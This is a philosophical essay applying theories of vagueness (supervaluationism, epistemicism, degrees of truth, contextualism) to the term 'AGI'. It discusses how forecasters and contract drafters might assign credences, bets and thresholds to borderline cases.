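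Supervaluationists offer little help in deciding which precisifications are acceptable. Weatherson notes that Keefe says little about this beyond requiring a precisification to respect penumbral connections. That requirement rules out the $100 billion definition, and a reading that makes a pocket calculator AGI fails because it reverses a clear case. But people disagree about which cases are clear. Most people think an early language model was clearly not AGI, but Agüera y Arcas thinks it was. A survey could show how common each use is, but someone would still have to decide how common a use must be to count as acceptable.

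### What to assert

The theory still supports a practical rule. Speakers should assert without qualification only what is true on every acceptable reading, and when a claim is true on only some readings, they should say which. In 2031, Ines shouldn't say that AGI has arrived, nor should Paul deny it. Both can say that the best system does 92 percent of professional tasks, which makes it AGI at a threshold of 80 or 90 percent but not at 95. To deny flatly that a system is AGI, a sceptic needs to show that it falls short on every acceptable reading, not just on some.

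When people dispute whether a reading is acceptable, the cautious course is to include it. Fine considered a similar policy for higher-order vagueness, which treats anything that "smacks of being a borderline case" as a clear borderline case. A speaker can still leave a reading out if she says so; otherwise one eccentric reading could block any claim. If she says "AGI has arrived, if a machine needn't be conscious to count", listeners know which reading she has excluded and can challenge her on that. Under this rule, Jensen Huang would have claimed in March 2026 that AGI had arrived by Lex Fridman's test of building a billion-dollar company, even one that soon failed. That claim is less impressive than "AGI has arrived" but much easier to check.

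## Epistemicism, degrees of truth and context

Supervaluationists hold that "the 92 percent machine is AGI" is neither true nor false. Epistemicists think it is either true or false, but nobody can find out which. Degree theorists think it is partly true, and contextualists think it can be true in one conversation and false in another.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can know. Its best-known modern defenders are Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson, who set out his version in *Vagueness* (1994). If they are right, one system in the row of 1,001 is the first AGI. The second premise of the sorites argument is then false, and ordinary logic doesn't need to be revised. Either Ines or Paul won their bet (Ines if the line is at 90.7 percent, Paul if it is at 93.2), but nobody can know which.

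Even epistemicists admit that this is hard to believe. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, rejects the view but credits it with the insight that nobody directly observes that a word lacks a sharp boundary. We observe only that competent speakers hesitate and disagree about some cases even when they have all the relevant information. They could do so either because there is no boundary or because they don't know where it is.

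Sorensen argued for sharp boundaries with a story about two clones who grow at the same rate, one of whom starts slightly earlier. Similarly, suppose two identical AI systems improve at the same rate, and one starts a day before the other. It seems that the first must become AGI before the second. Then at some moment one is AGI and the other isn't, however small we make the gap between them. Wright replies that an earlier start guarantees an earlier finish only if the finish is marked at least as precisely as the start. Evaporation has a precise finish, because water has evaporated from a bowl when none is left. "Has started to improve" is also precise, but "has become AGI" isn't, so the earlier start doesn't guarantee that the first system becomes AGI first. Wright admits that his reply depends on his own account of vagueness, so an epistemicist needn't accept it.

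### The margin for error

If there is a sharp line, epistemicists have to explain why nobody can find it. Williamson's explanation starts from an ordinary fact about estimates. Suppose a stadium holds exactly 20,000 people, and a spectator glances around and says "at least 20,000". She is right, but only by luck, because she would have said the same if there had been 19,990. She could *know* that there are at least 15,000, since an error of a few thousand wouldn't make that false. Knowledge based on a rough estimate therefore needs a margin for error. The argument applies this to AGI as follows:

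1. Suppose the line is at 90.7 percent, so that system 907 is the first AGI.
2. Someone who says that system 907 is AGI is right, but only by luck. The line depends on how a great many people use the word. If they had used it slightly differently, the line would have been at 90.8, and she would have said the same thing.
3. So she can know that a system is AGI only if the one just below it is AGI too.
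4. To know where the line is, she would have to know that system 907 is AGI and that system 906 isn't. But by step 3, she can know that system 907 is AGI only if system 906 is AGI as well.
5. So nobody can know where the line is.

Ines and Paul already know what their machine can do, so in this argument the uncertainty must be about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson compares such a boundary to the weather in the distant future, which may depend on the flap of a butterfly's wings.

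Wright doubts that this is enough. He imagines a row of canes between about five and a half and six and a half feet long, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. Nobody can tell by eye which is the last one under six feet, but anybody can find out with a tape measure, because we know exactly what "under six feet" means. A margin for error explains why one way of finding a boundary fails, but not why there could never be another method that finds the boundary of "AGI". Williamson can answer that such a method would have to be a rule for working out a word's boundary from everybody's use of it, and that nobody could recognise the correct rule without already knowing the boundary. That is a decent answer, but the explanation now depends mostly on the unknown rule.

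Wright also objects that the argument explains only why we can't know where the line is, not why we can't rule out other places near it. If the line is at 90.7, systems 914 and 915 are both AGI, so someone could know without contradiction that the line doesn't fall between them. A wider margin seems to answer this objection. If knowledge requires a margin of 20 systems, nobody can know that system 914 is AGI, because system 894 isn't.

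Other philosophers reject Williamson's explanation of our ignorance, even if they allow the sharp lines. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, assume for most of their paper that the lines exist and argue that Williamson hasn't explained why we don't know where they are. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that some inexact knowledge needs no margin for error, because the quantity couldn't easily have been different. Sorensen's own explanation is that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false, so there is nothing to find. Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, replies that Sorensen's criticism of the margins misidentifies the principles involved.

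### Could people's use of "AGI" fix a line?

Wright's most basic objection is that epistemicists can't say what would put the line in one place rather than another. He asks what about our use of "tall" could make it begin at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches. Williamson answers that meaning depends on use, in that two communities couldn't use a word in exactly the same way and mean different things by it. He adds that nobody, whatever their theory, can calculate meanings from use. This seems a fair reply about "tall", where we at least know that the boundary must be a height.

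Epistemicism is less convincing for "AGI", because people also disagree about what to measure. Some count the first large language models as AGI, and others are waiting for a conscious machine. It is hard to believe that such varied usage fixes a single line at, say, 90.7 percent of professional tasks. An epistemicist could say instead that different groups use the word in different senses, each with its own hidden line. If the line is at 84.1 percent in Ines's circle and 93.6 percent in Paul's, the two were betting on different things. But a smaller group provides less usage to determine where its line falls.

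Facts about the world sometimes settle a word's boundary where usage doesn't. People intended "water" to apply to whatever the stuff in rivers and lakes turned out to be, so chemists could discover what counts as water. Some AI researchers may use "AGI" in a similar way, for whatever property gives people their flexibility. If there is such a property, and a machine either has it or lacks it, research could reveal a boundary that nobody knows today. That discovery wouldn't settle what counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter, though, because the charter defines AGI by the value of the work it can do.

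Williamson also suggests that falsehood is the default. If the way people use the term supports "this is AGI" and "this is not AGI" equally, nothing makes the first statement true, so it is false. His example is an invented word, "dommal", stipulated to apply to all dogs and to nothing that isn't a mammal. The stipulation doesn't mention cats, and he accepts that cats therefore aren't dommals. Wright compares this to a committee that decides to interview Jones, decides to interview nobody without a PhD, and then adjourns. It would be silly to conclude that Dr Smith won't get an interview, because the committee hasn't decided yet. Similarly, when a contract defines AGI incompletely, the cases it doesn't mention seem more like undecided cases than implicitly rejected ones.

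In the worked example, usage supports Ines's side, since the 92 percent machine qualifies as AGI under thresholds with a combined weight of 0.7. But epistemicists can't conclude that she won, because they don't know how usage determines the cutoff for AGI and have no reason to assume that majority usage determines it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the line may also move if usage changes over time. Suppose it was at 91.4 percent in 2026 and had risen to 93 by 2031, because capable machines had become ordinary. Ines's forecast of "AGI by 2030" was then true in the sense her words had when she made it, but a newspaper that says in 2031 that AGI hasn't arrived is also right. It is fairer to judge her by the 2026 line, as with old forecasts of "superintelligence". If she meant "a machine that people in 2031 will call AGI", she should have said so, because that is partly a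 forecast about language.

### Partly true

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a statement about a borderline case is true to a degree, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Lotfi Zadeh developed this idea in fuzzy logic. Nicholas Smith defends it in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), arguing that baldness comes in degrees, so the truth of "he is bald" should too.

In the worked example, we can take the degree of truth to be the total weight of the thresholds that a system meets. The 92 percent machine meets the thresholds at 80 and 90, so "this is AGI" is true to degree 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and "this is not AGI" is true to degree 0.3. A degree theorist thinks there is nothing further to find out, so these degrees aren't probabilities that some hidden fact favours Ines or Paul.

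Degrees can explain why each step of the sorites argument looks true. With only three thresholds, the degree of truth jumps at 80, 90 and 95 percent, so we need to spread the weights more smoothly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does this for "tall" with a bell curve of thresholds centred on 180 centimetres, so the degree of truth rises along an S-shaped curve. Suppose the degree to which a system is AGI rises evenly from 0 at 80 percent to 0.7 at 92, then evenly to 1 at 95. Each system is then AGI to a degree at most 0.01 higher than the one before.

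In a common version of fuzzy logic, if B is less true than A, "if A, then B" falls short of full truth by the difference. "System 919 is not AGI" is true to degree 0.306 and "system 920 is not AGI" to degree 0.300, so "if system 919 is not AGI, then system 920 isn't either" is true to degree 0.994. Every step in the row is true to at least degree 0.99. But the shortfalls in the 150 steps from 80 to 95 percent add up to 1, which is the full difference between a true statement and a false one.

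This explanation is attractive but incomplete. Graff (2000) objects in *Shifting Sands* that unless someone explains what degrees of truth are, we have no reason to think people would naturally mistake 0.99 for 1.

### Combining degrees

Fuzzy logic usually gives "A and B" the degree of whichever part is less true, and "A or B" the degree of whichever part is more true. So "the 92 percent machine is AGI and it is not AGI" gets the lower of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.3. Critics object that a contradiction should be completely false. The same rule gives 0.3 to "a 90 percent machine is AGI and the 92 percent machine isn't", although no acceptable threshold would make this claim true.

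Defenders can reply that people do talk this way. Someone may well say that a man of medium height "is and isn't" tall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that people describe borderline cases as "both" about as readily as "neither". But someone who says this of a machine may only mean that it is AGI in some ways and not in others, which isn't a contradiction. The reply also doesn't help with the 90 percent machine, since nobody would say that the worse machine is AGI and the better one isn't.

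The philosopher Dorothy Edgington kept the degrees, which she called "verities", but combined them like probabilities. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we counted A as true. If we count the machine as AGI, "it is not AGI" has verity 0, so the contradiction "it is AGI and it is not AGI" has verity 0.7 × 0 = 0.

| Statement | Minimum and maximum rules | Edgington's verities |
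|---|---|---|
| The 92 percent machine is AGI | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The 92 percent machine is not AGI | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It is AGI and it is not | 0.3 | 0 |
| It is AGI or it is not | 0.7 | 1 |
| A 90 percent machine is AGI and the 92 percent machine is not | 0.3 | 0 |

Verities also make better sense of hedging. Paul won't agree that the machine is AGI, but he might happily agree that it is "either AGI or just short of it". If "AGI" is true of the machine to degree 0.7 and "just short of it" to degree 0.3, the maximum rule gives the hedged statement 0.7, the same as the unhedged one. Edgington's rule adds the two degrees, because the machine can't be both, and gives the hedged statement 1.

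Her method also deals with the sorites. We can restate each step as "it is not the case that system *n* falls short of AGI while system *n* + 1 is AGI". In a valid argument, the conclusion can fall short of full verity by no more than the combined shortfall of the premises. Two premises that each fall short by 0.01 can therefore support a conclusion that falls short by 0.02, and over the whole row the possible shortfall reaches 1. Someone can therefore accept every step as nearly true without accepting the conclusion. The drawback is that the verities of the parts don't determine the verity of the whole, but we already had a reason to accept that from Fine's example of the pink and red blob.

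### Is 0.7 too exact?

The number 0.7 came from assumed weights. Real speakers haven't agreed on any weights, and it would be odd to claim that some real machine is AGI to degree 0.7 and not 0.69. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury makes a more general objection to degree theories, writing that "You do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." Degree theorists dislike having one sharp line between true and false, but they accept infinitely many sharp lines, such as the one between statements that are true to at least degree 0.7 and all the rest.

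The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an answer for the degree theorist. A polygon gets closer to a circle as we add sides, so it can be a useful model of the circle even though the circle has no straight lines. In the same way, exact degrees may model vague language well without being literally part of it. Smith instead answers that a vague statement has no single correct degree, because there are several acceptable ways of assigning degrees. For example, if the weights on 80, 90 and 95 could equally well be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, then the degree for the 92 percent machine could be 0.6 or 0.8.

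These replies work quite well if people treat a degree as a rough summary, but they don't justify an argument that depends on its second decimal place. A single scale of degrees also hides the problem of comparing a broad system with a more reliable one, because it ranks every pair of systems.

### A line that moves with the purpose

Contextualists think that the boundary of a vague word shifts from one occasion of use to another. Often this is because the comparison class changes, as when someone is rich for a philosopher but not for a Microsoft executive. A machine could likewise be very general by the standards of chatbots but not at all general by the standards of accountants.

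The speaker's purpose can also affect whether a vague term applies. Graff (Delia Graff Fara, whose objection to supervaluationism came up in the last section) imagines a casting agent who needs one actor to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, and another to play Mikhail Gorbachev, who had some. She can tell a man with a little hair "Sorry, you're not bald" when casting Brynner on Monday and "at least you're bald" when casting Gorbachev on Tuesday. She means bald for a man both times, so the difference comes from the role she needs to fill, not from the comparison class.

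Graff thinks that "expensive" means roughly "costing significantly more than is typical", and that what counts as significant depends on our interests. She gives the example of a child who sees a few grains fall from a coffee scoop and wonders why nobody replaces them. The amounts of coffee with and without those grains are different, but they are the same for present purposes, because measuring out the grains would be more trouble than it is worth.

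She uses this to explain why we can't find the line. When we compare two neighbours in a sorites series, they are obviously similar and not worth distinguishing, so both fall on the same side. The line can only be somewhere we aren't looking. Each step is true while we examine it, and we wrongly conclude that all the steps are true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the horizon, which moves away as we walk towards it.

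Diana Raffman described what happens to a speaker on the forced march. Suppose she says "not AGI" up to and including system 903 and switches to "AGI" at 904. When she switches, she also becomes inclined to call system 903 and several before it AGI, so she never treats two neighbours differently at the same moment. If she walks back down the row, she keeps saying "AGI" about systems she rejected on the way up. Raffman and two psychologists tested and confirmed this prediction. The same might happen with software releases. Someone who finally accepts that a new model is AGI may decide that the previous one already was.

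Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* shows how such movement could arise in a simple model. A program stores the ages 40, 47 and 50 as examples of middle age and accepts anyone up to five years outside that range, from 35 to 55. When it is given someone aged 53, it accepts them and adds 53 to its examples, so it now accepts people up to 58. Testing a case near the boundary has moved the boundary. Baumgaertner proves that the more flexible such a system is, the less precisely it can locate its own boundaries. This would hold even if the boundary were sharp at every moment, so our failure to find a boundary doesn't prove that there isn't one.

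### Shifts between conversations and within an argument

A contextualist holds that the 92 percent machine can be AGI for some purposes but not for others. A finance minister planning for job losses might reasonably draw the line at 80 percent, since a machine that capable would already change the labour market. A hospital manager who wants to leave a machine unsupervised might draw it at 95 percent. The minister can say "this is AGI" and the manager can say "this isn't" without contradicting each other. These shifts are harmless as long as listeners know which purpose the speaker has in mind.

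If a word's standard shifts within a single argument, the argument can look valid when it isn't. Suppose somebody argues that the machine is AGI, that AGI can safely work unsupervised, and that the machine can therefore safely work unsupervised. The first premise may be true with the line for AGI at 80 and the second with the line at 95, but neither line makes both true.

Contextualists say that the sorites argument makes a hidden shift of this kind. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, objects that we can word the argument so that the standard cannot shift. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", "now" must refer to the same time for both. Similarly, we can say of the row of systems, "if that one is AGI, then that one is too, and if that one is, then that one is", and so on to the end. The word "AGI" occurs only once, and the argument still seems convincing.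 Raffman (2005) replies to him in defence of contextualism in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points to sentences such as "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", in which the standard changes although "big" occurs only once, so Stanley's rule has exceptions. But elephants and fleas are obviously different kinds of thing, whereas neighbours in the row are almost identical systems compared with the same professionals, and Raffman still has to show that the standard can change there too.

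Contextualism also risks letting each party to a bet draw their own line, which the bet was meant to prevent. Ines could say that the line was at 90 for her purposes, and Paul could say that it was at 95 for his. Stewart Shapiro's version is stricter. He thinks that speakers may decide borderline cases for themselves, and that their judgement makes the statement true for that conversation as long as the audience accepts it. If Ines calls the machine AGI and Paul doesn't object, it is AGI in that conversation. But Paul does object, so neither judgement settles anything. They would have needed to agree on the purpose of the bet when they made it.

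### Advice for someone who has to draw the line

If epistemicists are right, AGI has a true threshold, but someone drafting a contract can't discover it. Even if she surveyed thousands of speakers, she wouldn't know how to derive the threshold from their answers. She should instead choose a threshold and define "AGI" by it in the contract. Her threshold will almost certainly differ from the true one, but that won't matter as long as nobody claims they are the same.

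Degrees of truth are more useful when the consequences can also come in degrees. If Ines and Paul each put $100 into the bet and agree to divide the money by degree of truth, Ines gets $140 and Paul gets $60. But a licence for AGI systems is either required or not, so the drafter still has to choose a threshold. She could require a licence whenever "this is AGI" is true to at least degree 0.5, which in the worked example means at 90 percent of tasks, or only when it is completely true, which means at 95 percent.

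Contextualists can tell her how to choose, because the rule's purpose gives her a reason to prefer one part of the scale to another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people who build image-sorting software face a similar choice. The software gives only a probability that a picture belongs in a category, and where to set the cutoff depends partly on the benefits and drawbacks of the results. The rule's purpose probably won't tell her whether to choose 95 percent or 94.9, but if the two are the same for present purposes, she can pick the round number. She then has to keep that cutoff, even when somebody points to a machine that scores 94.9 percent and asks why a tenth of a point should matter.

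## Putting a probability on a vague statement

Someone drafting a contract has to choose a threshold for AGI, but a forecaster can say "40 percent for AGI by 2030" without choosing one. She may be unsure what AI systems will be able to do, what counts as AGI, or both. Three forecasters could all say 40 percent for different reasons. The first defines AGI as doing at least 90 percent of professional tasks, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that some system will reach that level. The second is certain that the best system will do 92 percent of them, but is only 40 percent confident that this counts as AGI. The third has some of each doubt. Test results at the end of 2030 will settle the first forecaster's doubt but not the second's.

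The forecaster in the worked example is of the third kind. Her credences that X will reach 80, 90 and 95 are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, and she gives those thresholds weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Philosophers disagree about how she should combine these numbers into a credence in "AGI by 2030", and some doubt that she should combine them at all.

### A hidden line

Williamson regards borderline cases as cases of unavoidable ignorance, so an epistemicist can treat the position of the line as one more thing she doesn't know. If the weights are her credences about where the line is, her credence in AGI by 2030 is:

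0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.12 + 0.175 + 0.06 = 0.355

A forecaster who rounds to the nearest ten would call this 40 percent. (The sum assumes that the line doesn't depend on X. If people use "AGI" more strictly as machines improve, high values of X will tend to come with high lines, and the answer will probably be lower.)

She is unsure both where the line is and what X is. If she learned where the line was, her credence would move to 0.60, 0.35 or 0.20. If she learned X instead, it would move to 0 if X is below 80, 0.2 if X is between 80 and 90, 0.7 if X is between 90 and 95, and 1 if X is 95 or above. She can learn only X, so any doubt that remains once she knows it is permanent.

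Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, denies that our hesitation over borderline cases is due to ignorance. We don't want to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", even though we aren't missing any information about it. We are just as reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life on other planets in the galaxy, but that is because we lack information. Dorr also describes a simple language in which speakers hoot or yelp to communicate how much fruit is on a tree. A hoot makes listeners give more credence to larger amounts and a yelp makes them give more to smaller amounts, but their credence never jumps between one amount and the next. Someone who had counted the fruit might still keep quiet about a tree with a middling amount, because either noise would mislead the listener.

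Epistemicists can reply that anyone who doesn't know where the line is doesn't know all the relevant facts. This reply is consistent, but Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds the position "beyond belief". He points out that physicists distinguish questions with answers nobody can discover from questions with no answer. We can't discover some details of the inside of a black hole, but they are still facts. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Field thinks epistemicists blur this distinction when they treat "Is Joe rich?" like a question about the black hole.

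### Believing only what is definitely so

Field wants to explain why some questions aren't worth wondering about. Dietz, who criticises Field's explanation, illustrates the puzzle with a man called Alfred. If it is indefinite whether Alfred is bald, there seems to be no point in wondering whether he is. But Field keeps ordinary logic, in which Alfred is either bald or not, and it is odd to accept this and also think it pointless to ask which.

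Field's solution is to change the rules for degrees of belief and leave logic alone. On his model, a person's credence in a statement equals the probability that the statement is *definitely* true. If we take X ≥ 95 as definitely AGI and X < 80 as definitely not, the forecaster's credences are as follows:

- "AGI by 2030" gets 0.20.
- "No AGI by 2030" gets 0.40.
- "Neither is definitely so" gets 0.40.

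Her credence in "AGI by 2030 or no AGI by 2030" is still 1, because that statement is definitely true whatever happens. But her credences in its two halves add up to only 0.60. Field takes the missing 0.40 to measure how far she regards the question as indeterminate. If she were sure that X would fall outside the borderline region, her two credences would add up to 1 and be ordinary probabilities. The statistician Glenn Shafer had already developed a theory of belief functions of this general kind, for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

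The third figure is 0.40 only if the borderline region has sharp edges. Suppose 0.10 of that 0.40 belongs to values of X so close to 80 or 95 that it isn't definite whether they are borderline. Then her credence in "neither is definitely so" falls to 0.30, and the three figures add up to 0.90.

On this model she is exactly as confident of "it will be AGI" as of "it will definitely be AGI", which looks wrong because the second claim is stronger. Field answers that we also have to consider how strongly she believes the denials. With sharp edges, her credence is 0.80 in "it will not definitely be AGI" but only 0.40 in "it will not be AGI".

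If she learns that X was 92, Field's model gives her a credence of 0 that the machine is AGI and a credence of 0 that it isn't. This captures the idea that there is nothing to wonder about. But both credences are also 0 for a machine that does 80.1 percent of the tasks and for one that does 94.9 percent, so they don't show how close a borderline machine is to being a clear case. As a forecast, Field's 0.20 is best read as the probability of a machine that nobody could reasonably refuse to call AGI.

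### Expected truth

Nicholas Smith thinks that one kind of credence can cover both doubts. According to Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, his slogan is that "degree of belief is expected truth-value". To find an expected truth value, we multiply the degree of truth that a statement would have in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. In the example, "this is AGI" is true to degree 0, 0.2, 0.7 or 1, depending on the band in which X falls:

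0.40 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.05 + 0.105 + 0.20 = 0.355

This is the same number the epistemicist gets, because both sums combine the same weights with the same credences about X. But the epistemicist and Smith mean different things by it. Suppose X turns out to be 92, so that both say 0.7. The epistemicist thinks the machine either is AGI or isn't, and that she has a 0.3 chance of being wrong if she says it is. Smith thinks the statement is 0.7 true and there is nothing further for her to be wrong about.

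They also disagree about compound statements. An epistemicist has a credence of 0 in "the best system will be AGI and not AGI". If Smith uses the usual fuzzy rule for "and", that contradiction is true to degree 0.2 between 80 and 90 and 0.3 between 90 and 95. Its expected truth value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.095, so a forecaster would have to be nearly 10 percent confident of a contradiction. Using Edgington's verities instead would make the figure 0.

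Keefe considers the worry that degrees of uncertainty and degrees of vagueness have different structures, so a single scale can't represent both. One sign of this is that some people say a vague term both applies and doesn't apply to a borderline case, while someone who doesn't know how a coin landed isn't inclined to say that it landed both heads and tails.

### A range

Supervaluationists can give a separate credence for each acceptable way of drawing the line. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, represents a person's state of mind by a set of credences, one for each "sharpening", his word for a precisification. The forecaster's set contains 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, so she could report "20 to 60 percent". Field mentions a similar option, an interval from a person's credence in a statement to 1 minus her credence in its denial, which here is also 0.20 to 0.60.

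Williams doesn't fill in the gaps. None of the three thresholds gives the forecaster a credence of 0.50, so 0.50 isn't in her set, even though it falls within the range she reports. More thresholds would shrink the gaps.

| View | AGI by 2030 | No AGI by 2030 | AGI, after she learns that X is 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 0.355 | 0.645 | 0.7 |
| Field | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Smith | 0.355 | 0.645 | 0.7 |
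| One credence for each threshold | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0 or 1 |

A range can mislead readers because forecasters also give ranges for events they have defined exactly. Someone who finds the future of the economy too uncertain for an exact probability may say "30 to 40 percent" about such an event. Many philosophers represent that state of mind, too, by a set of credences. Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, suggests instead that the word "credence" is vague, so a claim about someone's credence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making "credence" precise. On either account, a reader who sees "20 to 60 percent for AGI" can't tell whether the forecaster's opinions about machines are vague or only the word "AGI" is.

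### Is it ordinary belief at all?

As we move along a sorites series, we become less confident that the word applies, and then more confident that it doesn't. Stephen Schiffer's theory starts from this observation, which Wright (2006) accepts in *Vagueness-Related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*. Schiffer holds that half-belief about a borderline case is a different attitude from half-belief about a coin toss, and that half-belief about a borderline case doesn't obey the laws of probability.

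Schiffer imagines a man who is borderline bald, borderline tall and borderline funny, so that we half-believe each description. If these were ordinary credences of 0.5 in independent facts, our credence that he is bald, tall and funny should be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Schiffer thinks we would also half-believe that he is all three. The difference would matter for AGI because many definitions require several things at once. If a definition required breadth, reliability and autonomy, our credence that a machine borderline in each was AGI would be 0.125 by the ordinary rule and 0.5 by Schiffer's.

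I would not expect either rule to be right in every case, says the cautious reader, and there is a reason for that caution.

If a generous reading of "broad" always goes with generous readings of "reliable" and "autonomous", half of the acceptable readings make all three true, which supports Schiffer's 0.5. If people can choose the readings separately, only an eighth of the combinations make all three true.

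Field objects that Schiffer needs two kinds of partial belief with different laws, whereas Field's own model has one kind, which behaves like ordinary probability when vagueness isn't an issue. The objection is especially strong for forecasts. A forecaster in 2026 has ordinary doubts about X and, if Schiffer is right, another kind of doubt about whether a machine with a middling X would count as AGI. "40 percent for AGI by 2030" mixes the two, so Schiffer needs another rule for combining them.

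Bacon (2018), in *Vagueness and Uncertainty*, a chapter of *Vagueness and Thought*, holds that people have real credences in vague claims and that these obey the ordinary laws of probability, so he argues at length against Field. He also rejects the view that a credence in a vague claim is just a certain pattern of credences in precise ones. On that view, "40 percent for AGI" would only summarise what the forecaster thinks about X. Spencer (2022) sets out one argument for vague propositions, which is that somebody can apparently be rationally uncertain without being uncertain about anything precise. Ines would be in that position in 2031 if she knew every test result and still wondered whether the machine was AGI.

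Bacon also objects to ranges because they allow options that a person can't compare. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030. A forecaster with a credence of 0.20 to 0.60 prefers neither the ticket nor 40 cents. She isn't indifferent either, because raising the offer to 41 cents wouldn't make her prefer the money. Many people will find that this describes how they feel about such a ticket, so the objection doesn't seem decisive.

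Bacon keeps one principle from the view he rejects, which he calls Rational Supervenience. It implies that two rational people who understand a vague claim, and start without evidence, must give it the same probability once they know all the precise facts. If Ines and Paul both know that X is 92, but she is 0.82 confident that the machine is AGI and he is 0.78 confident, then by this principle at least one of them is irrational or confused about the concept. That is hard to believe even when the vague word is "bald". Bacon could say that Ines and Paul have slightly different concepts of AGI, but then a forecaster who uses the word needs to tell her readers which concept she has.

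### Bets on borderline outcomes

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the classical way to measure a credence, which is to ask how much a person would pay for a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.30 in rain should think a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 30 cents. Philosophers use such prices to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability, because a person whose credences violate those laws may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

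Suppose one ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, another pays $1 if it doesn't, and a judge must rule that exactly one of them pays. A forecaster who buys and sells at Field's numbers will sell the pair for 20 + 40 = 60 cents and then pay out $1, losing 40 cents whatever the judge decides. If her prices added up to more than $1, she would lose money by buying the pair, so she avoids a sure loss only if they add up to exactly $1.

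But this assumes that exactly one ticket pays, and the terms of the bet could treat a borderline outcome differently. The table gives the fair price of each ticket under five sets of terms, using the forecaster's credences about X.

| What happens if X is between 80 and 95 | AGI ticket | No-AGI ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge applies a threshold of 90 | $0.35 | $0.65 | $1.00 |
| Both tickets pay | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.40 |
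| Neither ticket pays | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| The bet is off and buyers get their money back | $0.33 | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Each ticket pays according to its degree of truth | $0.355 | $0.645 | $1.00 |

If neither ticket pays out when X is borderline, Field's numbers are the right prices. A forecaster who pays 35.5 cents for one ticket and 64.5 cents for the other can then never make a profit, because she loses the whole dollar if X is borderline and only gets it back otherwise.

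When a borderline result cancels the bet, only the clear outcomes affect what a ticket is worth. The probability is 0.20 for a clear case of AGI and 0.40 for a clear case of no AGI, so the AGI ticket is worth 0.20 / 0.60, or about 33 cents. Somebody who sells both tickets at Field's prices loses 40 cents in every clear case and breaks even in the rest, so she can't make a profit on this bet either.

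So the betting argument shows only that a person's prices have to fit the terms of the bet, not which theory of credence is correct. Field would not expect his numbers to work as prices anyway, because he rejects the assumed link between accepting ordinary logic and having ordinary probabilities. His forecaster could also protect herself by offering to buy the AGI ticket for at most 20 cents and sell it for at least 60.

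Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, use the link between credence and betting to support the principle that anyone certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinately true. Their example is someone who is fully confident that Frida is tall but less than fully confident that this is determinately true. Full confidence would normally make her willing to bet at any odds that Frida is tall, which looks reckless if she thinks Frida may be a borderline case. But the bet is reckless only if she could lose it in a borderline case, and she couldn't if bets for and against Frida's being tall both pay in such cases.

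In a real prediction market, somebody usually has to decide which ticket pays, so the price a trader offers depends partly on how they expect that person to rule. A price of 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives therefore may not match anyone's credence that it will.

### Acting on an indeterminate question

Sometimes people have to act on a borderline question that no judge will settle. Williams discusses a man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, from which a man called Omega will emerge. It is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself, and somebody offers him an investment that will cost him a final party but make Omega rich. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

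| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha an ordinary 50 percent chance of survival, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, he has no such probability to use in averaging the columns. Williams develops a theory on which Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening, and should pick at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it.

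Suppose Ines learns that X is 92 and can buy a ticket worth $1 if the machine is AGI. If the threshold is set at 80 or 90, which have a combined weight of 0.7, the ticket is worth $1 and she should buy it at any lower price. If it is set at 95, the ticket is worth nothing. Under Williams's rule, she should therefore buy with a probability of 0.7, whether the price is 10 cents or 90. An epistemicist with a credence of 0.7 that the machine is AGI would always buy at 10 cents and never at 90. The epistemicist's policy seems more sensible for money, though Williams's may be better for questions such as Alpha's survival.

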